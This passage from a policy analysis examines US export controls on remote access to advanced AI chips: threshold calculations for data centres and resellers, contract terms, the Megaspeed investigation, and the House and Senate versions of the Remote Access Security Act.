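The reseller obtains the Frankfurt company's ownership chart and passes it to the neocloud. The neocloud can supply 757 H200s to listed-country customers without a licence. The logistics company has 200 of these, so 557 are left for the reseller's customers.

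The landlord then reports that another tenant, a competitor with its own servers and network, rents 100 H200s to a company in Shenzhen. If "data center" means a building, those chips count too. Another 557 for Frankfurt would then bring the total to 857 chips and 13,568,024 TPP, which is above the threshold even though each tenant alone would be below it.

"A single data center" can as easily mean the whole building as one tenant's part of it. The first reading seems odd because it makes one company's licence depend on a competitor's customers. Morrison Foerster's account of linked data centres, which is based on shared resources and workloads, gives some support for treating tenants separately, but the neocloud should check the amended definitions in part 772 before relying on that reading. A landlord can help while keeping each tenant's business confidential by collecting a total from each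 tenant and telling the others only how much room is left.

The neocloud takes the cautious course and lets the reseller give the Frankfurt company 450 chips, which brings the building to 750 H200s and 11,874,000 TPP. It then applies for a licence for the full 800, naming the reseller, the Frankfurt company and the Qingdao parent, and including the logistics company's existing 200. The reseller can sell its other 550 chips only to customers with no headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country.

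If the reseller had refused to identify its new customer, the neocloud would have had to assume the worst case and count all 1,000 of the reseller's chips. Adding the logistics company's 200 chips brings the total to 18,998,400 TPP. The neocloud could then have reduced the reseller's capacity or ended the contract, but it couldn't have written a useful licence application without knowing who the customer was.

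The leasing company still has duties after it signs the lease. If the neocloud goes bankrupt, the leasing company may take back 2,400 chips and look for a new operator. Supplying the chips to that operator is a fresh transfer, so the leasing company has to ask its questions again. A lender that repossesses chips would be in the same position, and may have no staff with experience classifying servers.

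### Contract terms that carry the duty down

Morrison Foerster advises data-centre operators and cloud providers to assess how the rule affects their contracts as well as their customer checks. For the sale in Madrid, the neocloud's contract with the reseller might contain these terms:

| Term | What the reseller agrees to | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Name each listed-country customer, its ultimate parent and its maximum chips before service starts | The reseller copies the customer's own description without checking it |
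| Resale limit | Give listed-country customers no more than 450 chips in total, and forbid them to resell | The limit is in the contract but not in the software |
| Audit | Produce ownership documents, customer contracts and usage logs within ten working days | The auditor gets a summary instead of the documents |
| Suspension | Let the neocloud freeze a customer's chips while it resolves a red flag | The customers share one account, so the neocloud can freeze only all of them |
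| Permission to report | Let the neocloud give these records to BIS | Local law restricts some of the data |

The resale limit and the right to suspend both depend on how the reseller sets up its service. If each end customer has a separate account with its own cap, the neocloud can see when an account's usage grows and can suspend one customer without interrupting the others. If the reseller runs everything through one account, the neocloud sees a single customer in Amsterdam using up to 1,000 chips, regardless of who the end customers are.

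A term that binds only the reseller stops working if one of its customers starts reselling. The contract therefore needs a clause that the reseller must repeat in its own contracts. It could read:

> The Reseller will not let a customer resell or share the Service without the Provider's written consent. Before asking for consent, the Reseller will identify the proposed user, its headquarters and its ultimate parent. The Reseller will include this clause in every customer contract.

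Resellers have a good commercial reason to resist naming their customers, because the neocloud could then approach those customers directly. The neocloud can agree not to solicit them for the length of the contract, or an independent accountant can check the reseller's full customer list and report only the listed-country customers and their chips. The neocloud would still need the names of those customers to investigate red flags and to apply for a licence.

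Contract terms passed down the chain can also be too broad. A nervous landlord may want the right to cut a tenant's electricity as soon as it suspects a breach, which would cut off every customer in the hall, including any hospitals. The tenant should ask for a narrower right, under which the landlord must first give notice and may require the tenant to suspend only the customer suspected of the breach.

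Contracts can't transfer the legal duty. If the reseller lies, the neocloud may be able to sue it for the cost of a penalty, but the reseller may not have the money. Compensation also won't persuade a supplier to deliver chips to a neocloud on the Entity List. An indemnity is worth having, but it is a poor substitute for a cap that the neocloud sets itself.

### The reseller rules that Commerce proposed in 2024

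In January 2024 Commerce took a more prescriptive approach, proposing to require American providers of rented computing infrastructure to run customer identification programmes. It had noticed that a foreign reseller could open one account with an American provider and use it to serve many customers the provider did not know about.

The proposal would have required an American provider to ensure that each of its foreign resellers kept its own written customer identification programme. The provider would have had to give Commerce a copy on request and certify every year that its programme and those of its resellers were in place. If a reseller failed to fix problems, the provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. American resellers would have counted as providers themselves.

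The proposal also covered the training of certain large AI models for foreign customers. A foreign reseller would have had 15 days to report such a training run to the American provider, which would have had to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Both duties would have applied whether or not anyone was suspicious.

| | 2024 proposal | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duty | American infrastructure providers | Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips |
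| What the reseller must have | A written identification programme | BIS describes no set programme |
| What triggers action | A foreign account, a failed programme or a reportable training run | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to listed-country customers |
| Role of the ultimate parent | Secondary, since the focus was on the people behind an account | Central |
| Status in early December 2026 | Proposed in 2024; not in force when the Biden administration left office | In force |

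The older design has the advantage that a company can tell when it has done enough to comply. An American provider could obtain a reseller's written programme, check that the reseller followed it and file the certificate. Under section 744.24, a neocloud must reach the right conclusion about companies it has no contract with, and BIS gives it no list of steps that would be enough to comply.

However, a well-written programme can still miss the parent company in Qingdao. The proposal also left out foreign cloud companies that bought their own chips, so the Lisbon neocloud would have had no duties to Commerce under it. The industry's objections in 2024 included the cost for smaller companies, the privacy of customers' data and this gap, which meant that customers who disliked the checks could move to a foreign provider.

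BIS could combine the two designs by requiring the same outcome as section 744.24 and letting a neocloud rely on a reseller's figures if the reseller follows a specified programme, keeps each customer in a separate account and accepts audits. Resellers would then have a reason to build such a programme, and neoclouds could compare resellers by their programmes.

### The Megaspeed case

The investigation of Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to find out who is behind a large buyer of chips. According to the official account that the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave on 16 November, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity through its own monitoring. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its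 "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person the same month and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, cites a Bloomberg estimate that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals, which Alice Huang is said to have helped arrange. The two figures needn't conflict, since one is for imports and the other is for deals.

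US officials suspect that Megaspeed helped move restricted chips to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the company is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) repeats a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate.

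The law treats these allegations differently. Sending the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal throughout the period. Letting Alibaba use chips that stayed in Johor would have been consistent with BIS's published opinions until November 2026, unless BIS is right that its older controls already covered some large rentals.

BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say a diversion had occurred. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Megaspeed says it did "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists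 S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance.

**What suppliers checked.** In October 2025 Nvidia told reporters that it had visited several Megaspeed sites and found a small commercial cloud business that the export rules allowed. Such a visit can confirm that the chips are in their racks but not who is using them over the network, and it provides little evidence of who controls the company that runs them. The two departments did not explain what Nvidia had checked before it began selling to Megaspeed, or why it had stopped.

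Officials are also looking into close ties between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. No public evidence so far shows that the ties affected Nvidia's checks, but a supplier would be wise to keep anyone with a personal connection to a customer out of the decision to approve that customer.

The US government has spent more than a year investigating who owns Megaspeed, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The company began as 7Road International, a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business. Liang reports that Singapore's company register lists Swiftdata, a Singapore company, as Megaspeed's owner since November 2023, and Tan Yong Pong as the sole director of both companies.

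It is also unclear who ran Megaspeed. Alice Huang was a director only from March to November 2023, yet US officials interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left that August but has not explained her role between November 2023 and June 2025. A supplier that checked only the list of directors in 2024 would not have seen her name.

When Liang's newspaper visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, it found an interior design firm. This proves little by itself, because a registered address doesn't have to be a working office. But it is a good reason to ask where a parent company's managers work, and so is finding that a multibillion-dollar chip buyer has only one director.

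Speedmatrix's financial arrangement with Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba-owned company among those newly listed, could also have raised questions. An ownership chart doesn't show lenders, so a neocloud's supplier should ask who is paying for the servers and what they get in return, particularly whether they get to use the chips.

Landlords and smaller suppliers had little public warning about Megaspeed. BIS inspected the company in June 2025 but did not list it for another 17 months, so anyone who screened its name against the Entity List in that time would have found nothing. The official reason for such delays may be that an early listing alerts the people under investigation, but waiting leaves other companies in the supply chain to do their own research.

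Malaysia's investment agency responded quickly to the listing. Tan reports that it will advise every data-centre operator in the country not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide services to them. This advice goes further than the Entity List, which restricts the supply of items subject to the EAR but doesn't by itself prohibit leasing space to a listed company. A landlord that already houses a listed tenant's servers needs legal advice on both Malaysian and US law before it does anything with them.

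BIS listed one of the seven companies, PT Megaspeed International, under Malaysia, but it is an Indonesian subsidiary, and the Malaysian trade ministry says it isn't a Malaysian company. A landlord in Jakarta whose screening software searches only for companies listed under Indonesia could miss it.

### Who bears the cost

Before the rule appeared, Wang (2026) predicted in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that a control on remote access would mean more compliance work for cloud and data-centre companies in South-East Asia. It is hard to say how much more, because BIS's estimate of about $17 per submission covers the paperwork but not renegotiating contracts and setting caps.

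One common claim is that rules like this favour large American cloud companies, because a compliance department costs much the same whatever a company's size. Another is that small operators carry more of the risk. To help compare these claims, the invented figures below assume that every chip is rented at $2 an hour all year, and that the large company spends ten times as much on compliance as the small one.

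| | Small operator | Large cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 1,500 | 150,000 |
| Annual revenue | $26 million | $2.6 billion |
| Annual compliance cost | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Share of chips needed to pass the threshold | 51% | 0.5% |

The fixed-cost claim is right that the duties burden small operators more, since the small operator pays ten times as large a share of its revenue. But 1.9% of revenue is probably not enough to drive it out of business, and the cost would fall somewhat if trade associations produced standard contracts or several operators shared a screening service.

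The small operator has the advantage in the last row. The threshold is the same for everyone, so the large company exceeds it by giving listed-country customers one chip in 200. Its sites are also more likely to be linked, and it may have hundreds of resellers to question. If a large company does any real business in China, it will almost certainly need licences. A small one can often stay below the threshold by turning down a single customer.

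But that single customer may be half of the small operator's business. Renting out 758 H100s brings in $13.3 million a year, more than 25 times the assumed cost of compliance. If BIS refuses a licence, the large company loses 0.5% of its revenue and the small one loses 51%. The small operator is also more likely to depend on one landlord, one lender and one supplier, any of which might stop doing business with it at the first sign of trouble.

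Unequal bargaining power makes this worse. A big cloud company can insist that its resellers disclose their customers, accept audits and pay for any breach. A small reseller has to accept these terms and then get the same promises from a customer that may be much larger than itself, so the duty to investigate can fall to the company with the fewest people to do it.

The clearest advantage for American companies is their exemption from the five-country licence, which has little to do with fixed costs. A Malaysian neocloud has to wait for that licence even if all its customers are Malaysian. The Business Times, a Singapore newspaper, reported in a November headline that the US curbs "tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants".

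On balance, the second claim is stronger. Compliance costs are a nuisance for a small operator, but a refused licence or a frozen delivery could put it out of business. The heaviest burden probably falls on medium-sized neoclouds with a few large customers and several resellers, because the smallest operators don't have enough chips to pass the threshold. More of them will pass it as they replace their chips with faster ones.

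## What would change if Congress licensed access itself

Under current law, an operator needs a licence when covered chips move or their use changes. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS also regulate remote access to those chips. BIS could then require a licence for a customer who rents eight chips that have never left Virginia. The bill leaves BIS to write the rules and decide whether to require such a licence.

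### The House and Senate versions

The House of Representatives passed its version of the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would add "remote access" to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the full text in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person using a network to access an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

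The scope of the Remote Access Security Act is very broad. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) equates items under US jurisdiction with items subject to the EAR, which include ordinary American software as well as advanced chips. The term "foreign person" covers people from Sweden as well as China. The risk finding concerns the use of an item, so a single finding on advanced chips might cover every foreign person who uses them.

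Some representatives may not have realised how broad the bill was. In the floor debate, Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill defined remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That limit is in the Senate version, S. 3519, but not in the text the House was debating. The table compares the House text with the Senate's, as published in the U.S. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

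| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on BIS's Commerce Control List, which includes advanced chips |
| Users | Any foreign person | "Foreign persons of concern" linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Service | Any network connection | Rented infrastructure only |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
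| Risk finding | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

A foreign person of concern can be one of the four governments, or an entity that is located or headquartered in one of those countries or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Section 744.24 uses the same headquarters tests, but for more than 20 countries. The word "located" is broader, and could cover a Munich company's branch office in Shanghai. The Senate definition also includes any person "subject to the jurisdiction" of one of the four governments. That might cover a Chinese student in Toronto, since some Chinese laws apply to citizens abroad.

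"Has demonstrated" is a harder test for the Secretary to meet than "could pose", because it seems to require evidence that a risk has already appeared. The Senate text's examples of risks include training AI models that make weapons of mass destruction much easier to build, offensive hacking, and surveillance that undermines human rights. The words "such as" come before these examples, so the Secretary could rely on other risks too.

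### When an operator would have to act

Neither version would impose duties on operators as soon as it became law. BIS would first have to decide which items and users needed licences and how it would review applications, as Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains. BIS could keep the threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, lower it or drop it. The Secretary would have to keep Congress informed about planned rules and their economic effects, but the House text expressly says BIS wouldn't need the committees' approval.

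BIS used the 2018 Act to skip advance public comment on the remote-access rule, and the new power would be part of the same Act, so operators might get very little warning of a new duty.

The Senate received the House bill on 13 January 2026, and the Senate's own version went to the Banking Committee. The measure was still pending when Freshfields described it on 30 July, and it had not become law by mid-November. Freshfields thought Congress might attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill, so operators can check the final text of that bill for the words "remote access".

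If Congress doesn't pass the bill before 3 January 2027, both versions lapse and the sponsors must start again. Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections, which doesn't obviously hurt the bill's chances, since two of the four senators who introduced it are Democrats and Democrats spoke for it in the House. The remote-access rule may have made the bill seem less urgent. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's China committee, called the rule "an important step" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

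### What would change in an operator's work

The biggest change would be for data centres inside the United States, most of which probably need no licence under section 744.24 today. Both versions would let BIS regulate foreign users of American data centres. An operator in Virginia might then have to identify its Chinese customers in the same way as one in Osaka. The Osaka operator might keep its existing duties, because neither version repeals section 744.24. It could need one licence for the use of its chips and another for the customer's access, unless BIS merged the two controls.

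**Identifying users.** Section 744.24 is about companies, so an operator usually needs to find out only where a customer and its ultimate parent are based. Under the House text, BIS could require it to identify the people who use each account, which could include the operator's own staff. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS advised in 2011 that a cloud provider didn't need special licences for foreign IT staff who could see controlled data on its systems. But an Indian engineer who maintains servers in Virginia from home might fit the House definition of remote access. The bill doesn't exempt such work, though BIS presumably would.

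The House text also covers access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Freshfields reads this as requiring at least negligence about the fact that someone is using the item remotely. If BIS applied that standard to operators, a careless one could no longer defend itself by arguing that it lacked "knowledge" in the EAR's sense. The wording is odd because it describes the access, not the provider's state of mind. The House text keeps the existing standard of intent for criminal cases. The Senate version omits the quoted phrase.

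BIS could license a customer's access directly. The operator would no longer have to work out whether a delivery or a change of use had occurred, and BIS could regulate a service that had continued unchanged since before November 2026. A customer could also keep its licence when it moved from one data centre to another, if BIS allowed that. But without a threshold for requiring a licence, the number of applications could grow quickly. BIS expects the remote-access rule to add about 970 submissions a year, and one operator with 500 small Chinese customers could file more than half that number.

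An operator now needs records showing how many chips a customer could use and who owned the customer. Under the Senate text, it would also need to show where each user was, because access from inside the United States wouldn't be covered. Login addresses would become evidence of whether the law applied, even though they are easy to disguise. Latham & Watkins suggest that companies consider location screening, stronger identity checks and audit logs now. They also recommend reviewing contracts and planning for customers to lose access while a licence is pending. The contract changes are worth making soon because they cost little and would also help with section 744.24.

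**Software and AI models.** The Senate version covers only rented infrastructure, as the US standards agency defines it. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that this leaves out "platform" services, in which the provider manages the system and supplies the training tools. A Chinese developer could train the same model on the same chips by buying a platform service instead. The gap looks like a mistake, and IAPS recommends adding platform services to the bill.

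The House bill would go much further, because it appears to include finished software that customers use over the internet. In 2014 BIS said that such use was not an export of the software if the customer didn't download it. Under the House bill, BIS could require a licence for a foreigner to use an American chatbot if the Secretary made the risk finding.

The government has already tried to control AI models with its existing powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. According to IAPS, the letter relied on controls on military intelligence and didn't make clear whether using a model online counted as an export or transfer. Anthropic still shut off access, and restored it on 1 July. IAPS argues that Congress could use the bill to set clear limits on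 such controls, which seems better than leaving companies to interpret unclear letters.

### A Hangzhou company renting chips in Virginia

In this invented example, a robotics company headquartered in Hangzhou has a Delaware subsidiary with an office in San Jose, California. The subsidiary rents 1,000 H100s from an operator in Virginia. Engineers in both cities use the chips to train a model for warehouse robots.

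Under present law the operator probably needs no licence for this service because the chips stay in the United States, even though their aggregate TPP is 15,832,000. It still has to check for sanctions and for military or weapons uses. If it provided the same chips from Osaka, it would need a licence.

If Congress passed the bill and BIS used its new power as widely as the text allows, whether a licence was required would depend on who was using the Virginia chips and which version of the bill had passed.

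| User of the Virginia chips | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Company engineer in Hangzhou | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese citizen in San Jose on a work visa | Possibly | No |
| American engineer in San Jose | Probably not | No |
| Engineer at an unrelated company in Munich | Yes | No |

The House text doesn't clearly cover the subsidiary, because a company incorporated in the United States isn't a foreign person under the 2018 Act. The Senate text covers it because its parent is in Hangzhou, but only when the access comes from outside the United States.

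The operator would have to suspend the Hangzhou accounts until it had a licence, but could probably leave the San Jose accounts open. It would also need a way to detect engineers in Hangzhou connecting through a computer in the San Jose office, since those logins would appear to come from California.

A larger gap would remain, because the San Jose engineers could train the model and send it to Hangzhou. BIS repealed its specific control on model weights in November, so sending the weights would normally need a licence only if some other control applied. Section 744.24 is stronger here because it covers computing "for" a listed-country company as well as access by one. If Congress wants to stop Chinese companies from benefiting from American chips, it should probably add similar wording to the bill.

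### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

The bill's supporters mostly point to a few large contracts. In a letter to senators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and three other signatories cite Tencent's access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese provider. Noah Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) adds INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia. A Tom's Hardware article, *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, describes a planned cluster of 500 racks with 72 chips each.

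| Customer | Blackwell chips | Approximate aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent | 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance | 36,000 | 1.3 billion | 108 |

These figures use the B200's TPP of 36,000 for every chip. They show that Chinese companies rent on a large scale, but also that the best-known contracts far exceed the remote-access rule's threshold. BIS can now deal with such contracts without the bill, as long as the chips are abroad and in one data centre or linked ones. Senator Dave McCormick's argument that BIS "has no authority to require a license" is therefore much less persuasive than it was a year ago (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

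Nobody has published a reliable total for the US computing power China rents through the cloud. IAPS estimates that rented chips could increase China's access to advanced computing power by at least 60% in 2026. Its underlying number comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), which gives a range from 670,000 to about 9 million "H100-equivalents", the number of H100 chips with the same computing power.

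King's upper figure starts from an estimate that chip companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million, and then removing the chips that leading American AI developers use leaves 11 million. After sorting through the remaining buyers, King arrives at about 9 million that anyone could rent. This figure is an upper limit on what Chinese companies could use, and is almost no evidence of their actual use.

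The lower figure comes from press reports of particular contracts, and King thinks it is probably closer to the truth. But it could be too high, since some of the reported clusters may open late or never. It could also be much too low if large contracts have stayed secret. For example, Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that one campus in Johor has 584,000 H100-equivalents, and lists the owner of the chips as unknown. If Chinese companies rent most of that campus and King's figure doesn't include it, the real total is nearly twice as high.

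The 60% also depends on how much computing power China has of its own. If renting 670,000 H100-equivalents is a 60% increase, China must have about 1.1 million without renting. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million, based on demand for AI services and training. The same rentals would add only 24% to that. The estimates may not count the same chips or cover the same date, so I wouldn't put much weight on either percentage.

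### Whether access licensing is worth its costs

Representative Bill Huizenga gave the supporters' main argument in the House debate: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) makes the same case. Until the remote-access rule took effect, Nvidia and its cloud partners could reply that the rules deliberately treated renting differently from buying. An Nvidia spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the rules allowed such clouds outside China "by design", as The Decoder reports. BIS gave up most of that position in November, so the remaining question is whether to extend the control to American data centres and smaller rentals.

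Supporters have a good argument for licensing access to American data centres too. Noah Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese customers to rent in the United States instead, and the remote-access rule now creates that incentive. There is some precedent in an older report by The Information, repeated in TweakTown's *Loophole*, that ByteDance rented Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States. But public evidence about such rentals is thin, and Tan thinks Chinese companies have mostly preferred other countries because American agencies can watch them more easily in the United States.

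Another argument against the bill is that intelligence agencies could lose information about Chinese developers if BIS drove them out of American data centres. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. How much the agencies learn this way isn't public. BIS could keep some of the benefit by granting licences with reporting conditions, though a developer with something to hide would probably go elsewhere.

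Supporters also argue that civilian computing power can help China's military. The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a Georgetown University analysis of thousands of AI-related Chinese military contracts, in which nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership ties. This is good evidence that an operator can't identify military suppliers by state ownership alone, but it doesn't show that those suppliers used rented American chips.

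INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells have about two and a half times the aggregate TPP of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024. Tan reports a counterargument that they could fine-tune an advanced model but were far too few to train a new one. That argument understates what a customer can do with such a cluster, although the cluster might not be enough for the largest models of 2026.

Critics have a stronger case about BIS's capacity. Tan notes that government auditors have found BIS stretched by hardware controls alone, and neither version of the bill includes money for more staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8152, Remote Access Security Act* (2024) estimated that the 2024 version would cost about $8 million through 2029, which seems modest for a system that could cover every foreign user of an American cloud. BIS could keep the work manageable by setting a high threshold,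 as Tan suggests, but small rentals would then not need a licence.

Much of the cost would fall on cloud companies, which have built their compliance systems around BIS's view that computing power isn't an export. Foreign operators might also buy Chinese chips to avoid the checks. That risk is limited for now because Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to spare for export, but it could grow during a five- or seven-year contract. Tan adds that China might retaliate, as it did by restricting rare earths after BIS extended its controls to affiliates in 2025.

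Lawmakers have narrowed the bill somewhat in response to the objection that it is too broad. As introduced in April 2025, the House bill required no finding of risk and let BIS add "any other form of access" by regulation, according to Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House removed that catch-all and added the finding, which Baker McKenzie thinks may keep some cloud services outside the controls. The Senate version is narrower still. It would not cover the Munich engineer in the earlier example, and the power would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

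The Senate version would also require Commerce to consult the public, hold a roundtable with industry and publish a report on how to protect privacy, reduce compliance costs and speed up licensing. The report would be due a year after enactment, but BIS could issue its first rules before then. The report would cover the costs of companies "seeking licenses", but an operator can also spend a great deal on checking customers and then find that it doesn't need a licence. Congress could make the report more useful by including those operators and requiring Commerce to finish it before any licence requirement takes effect.
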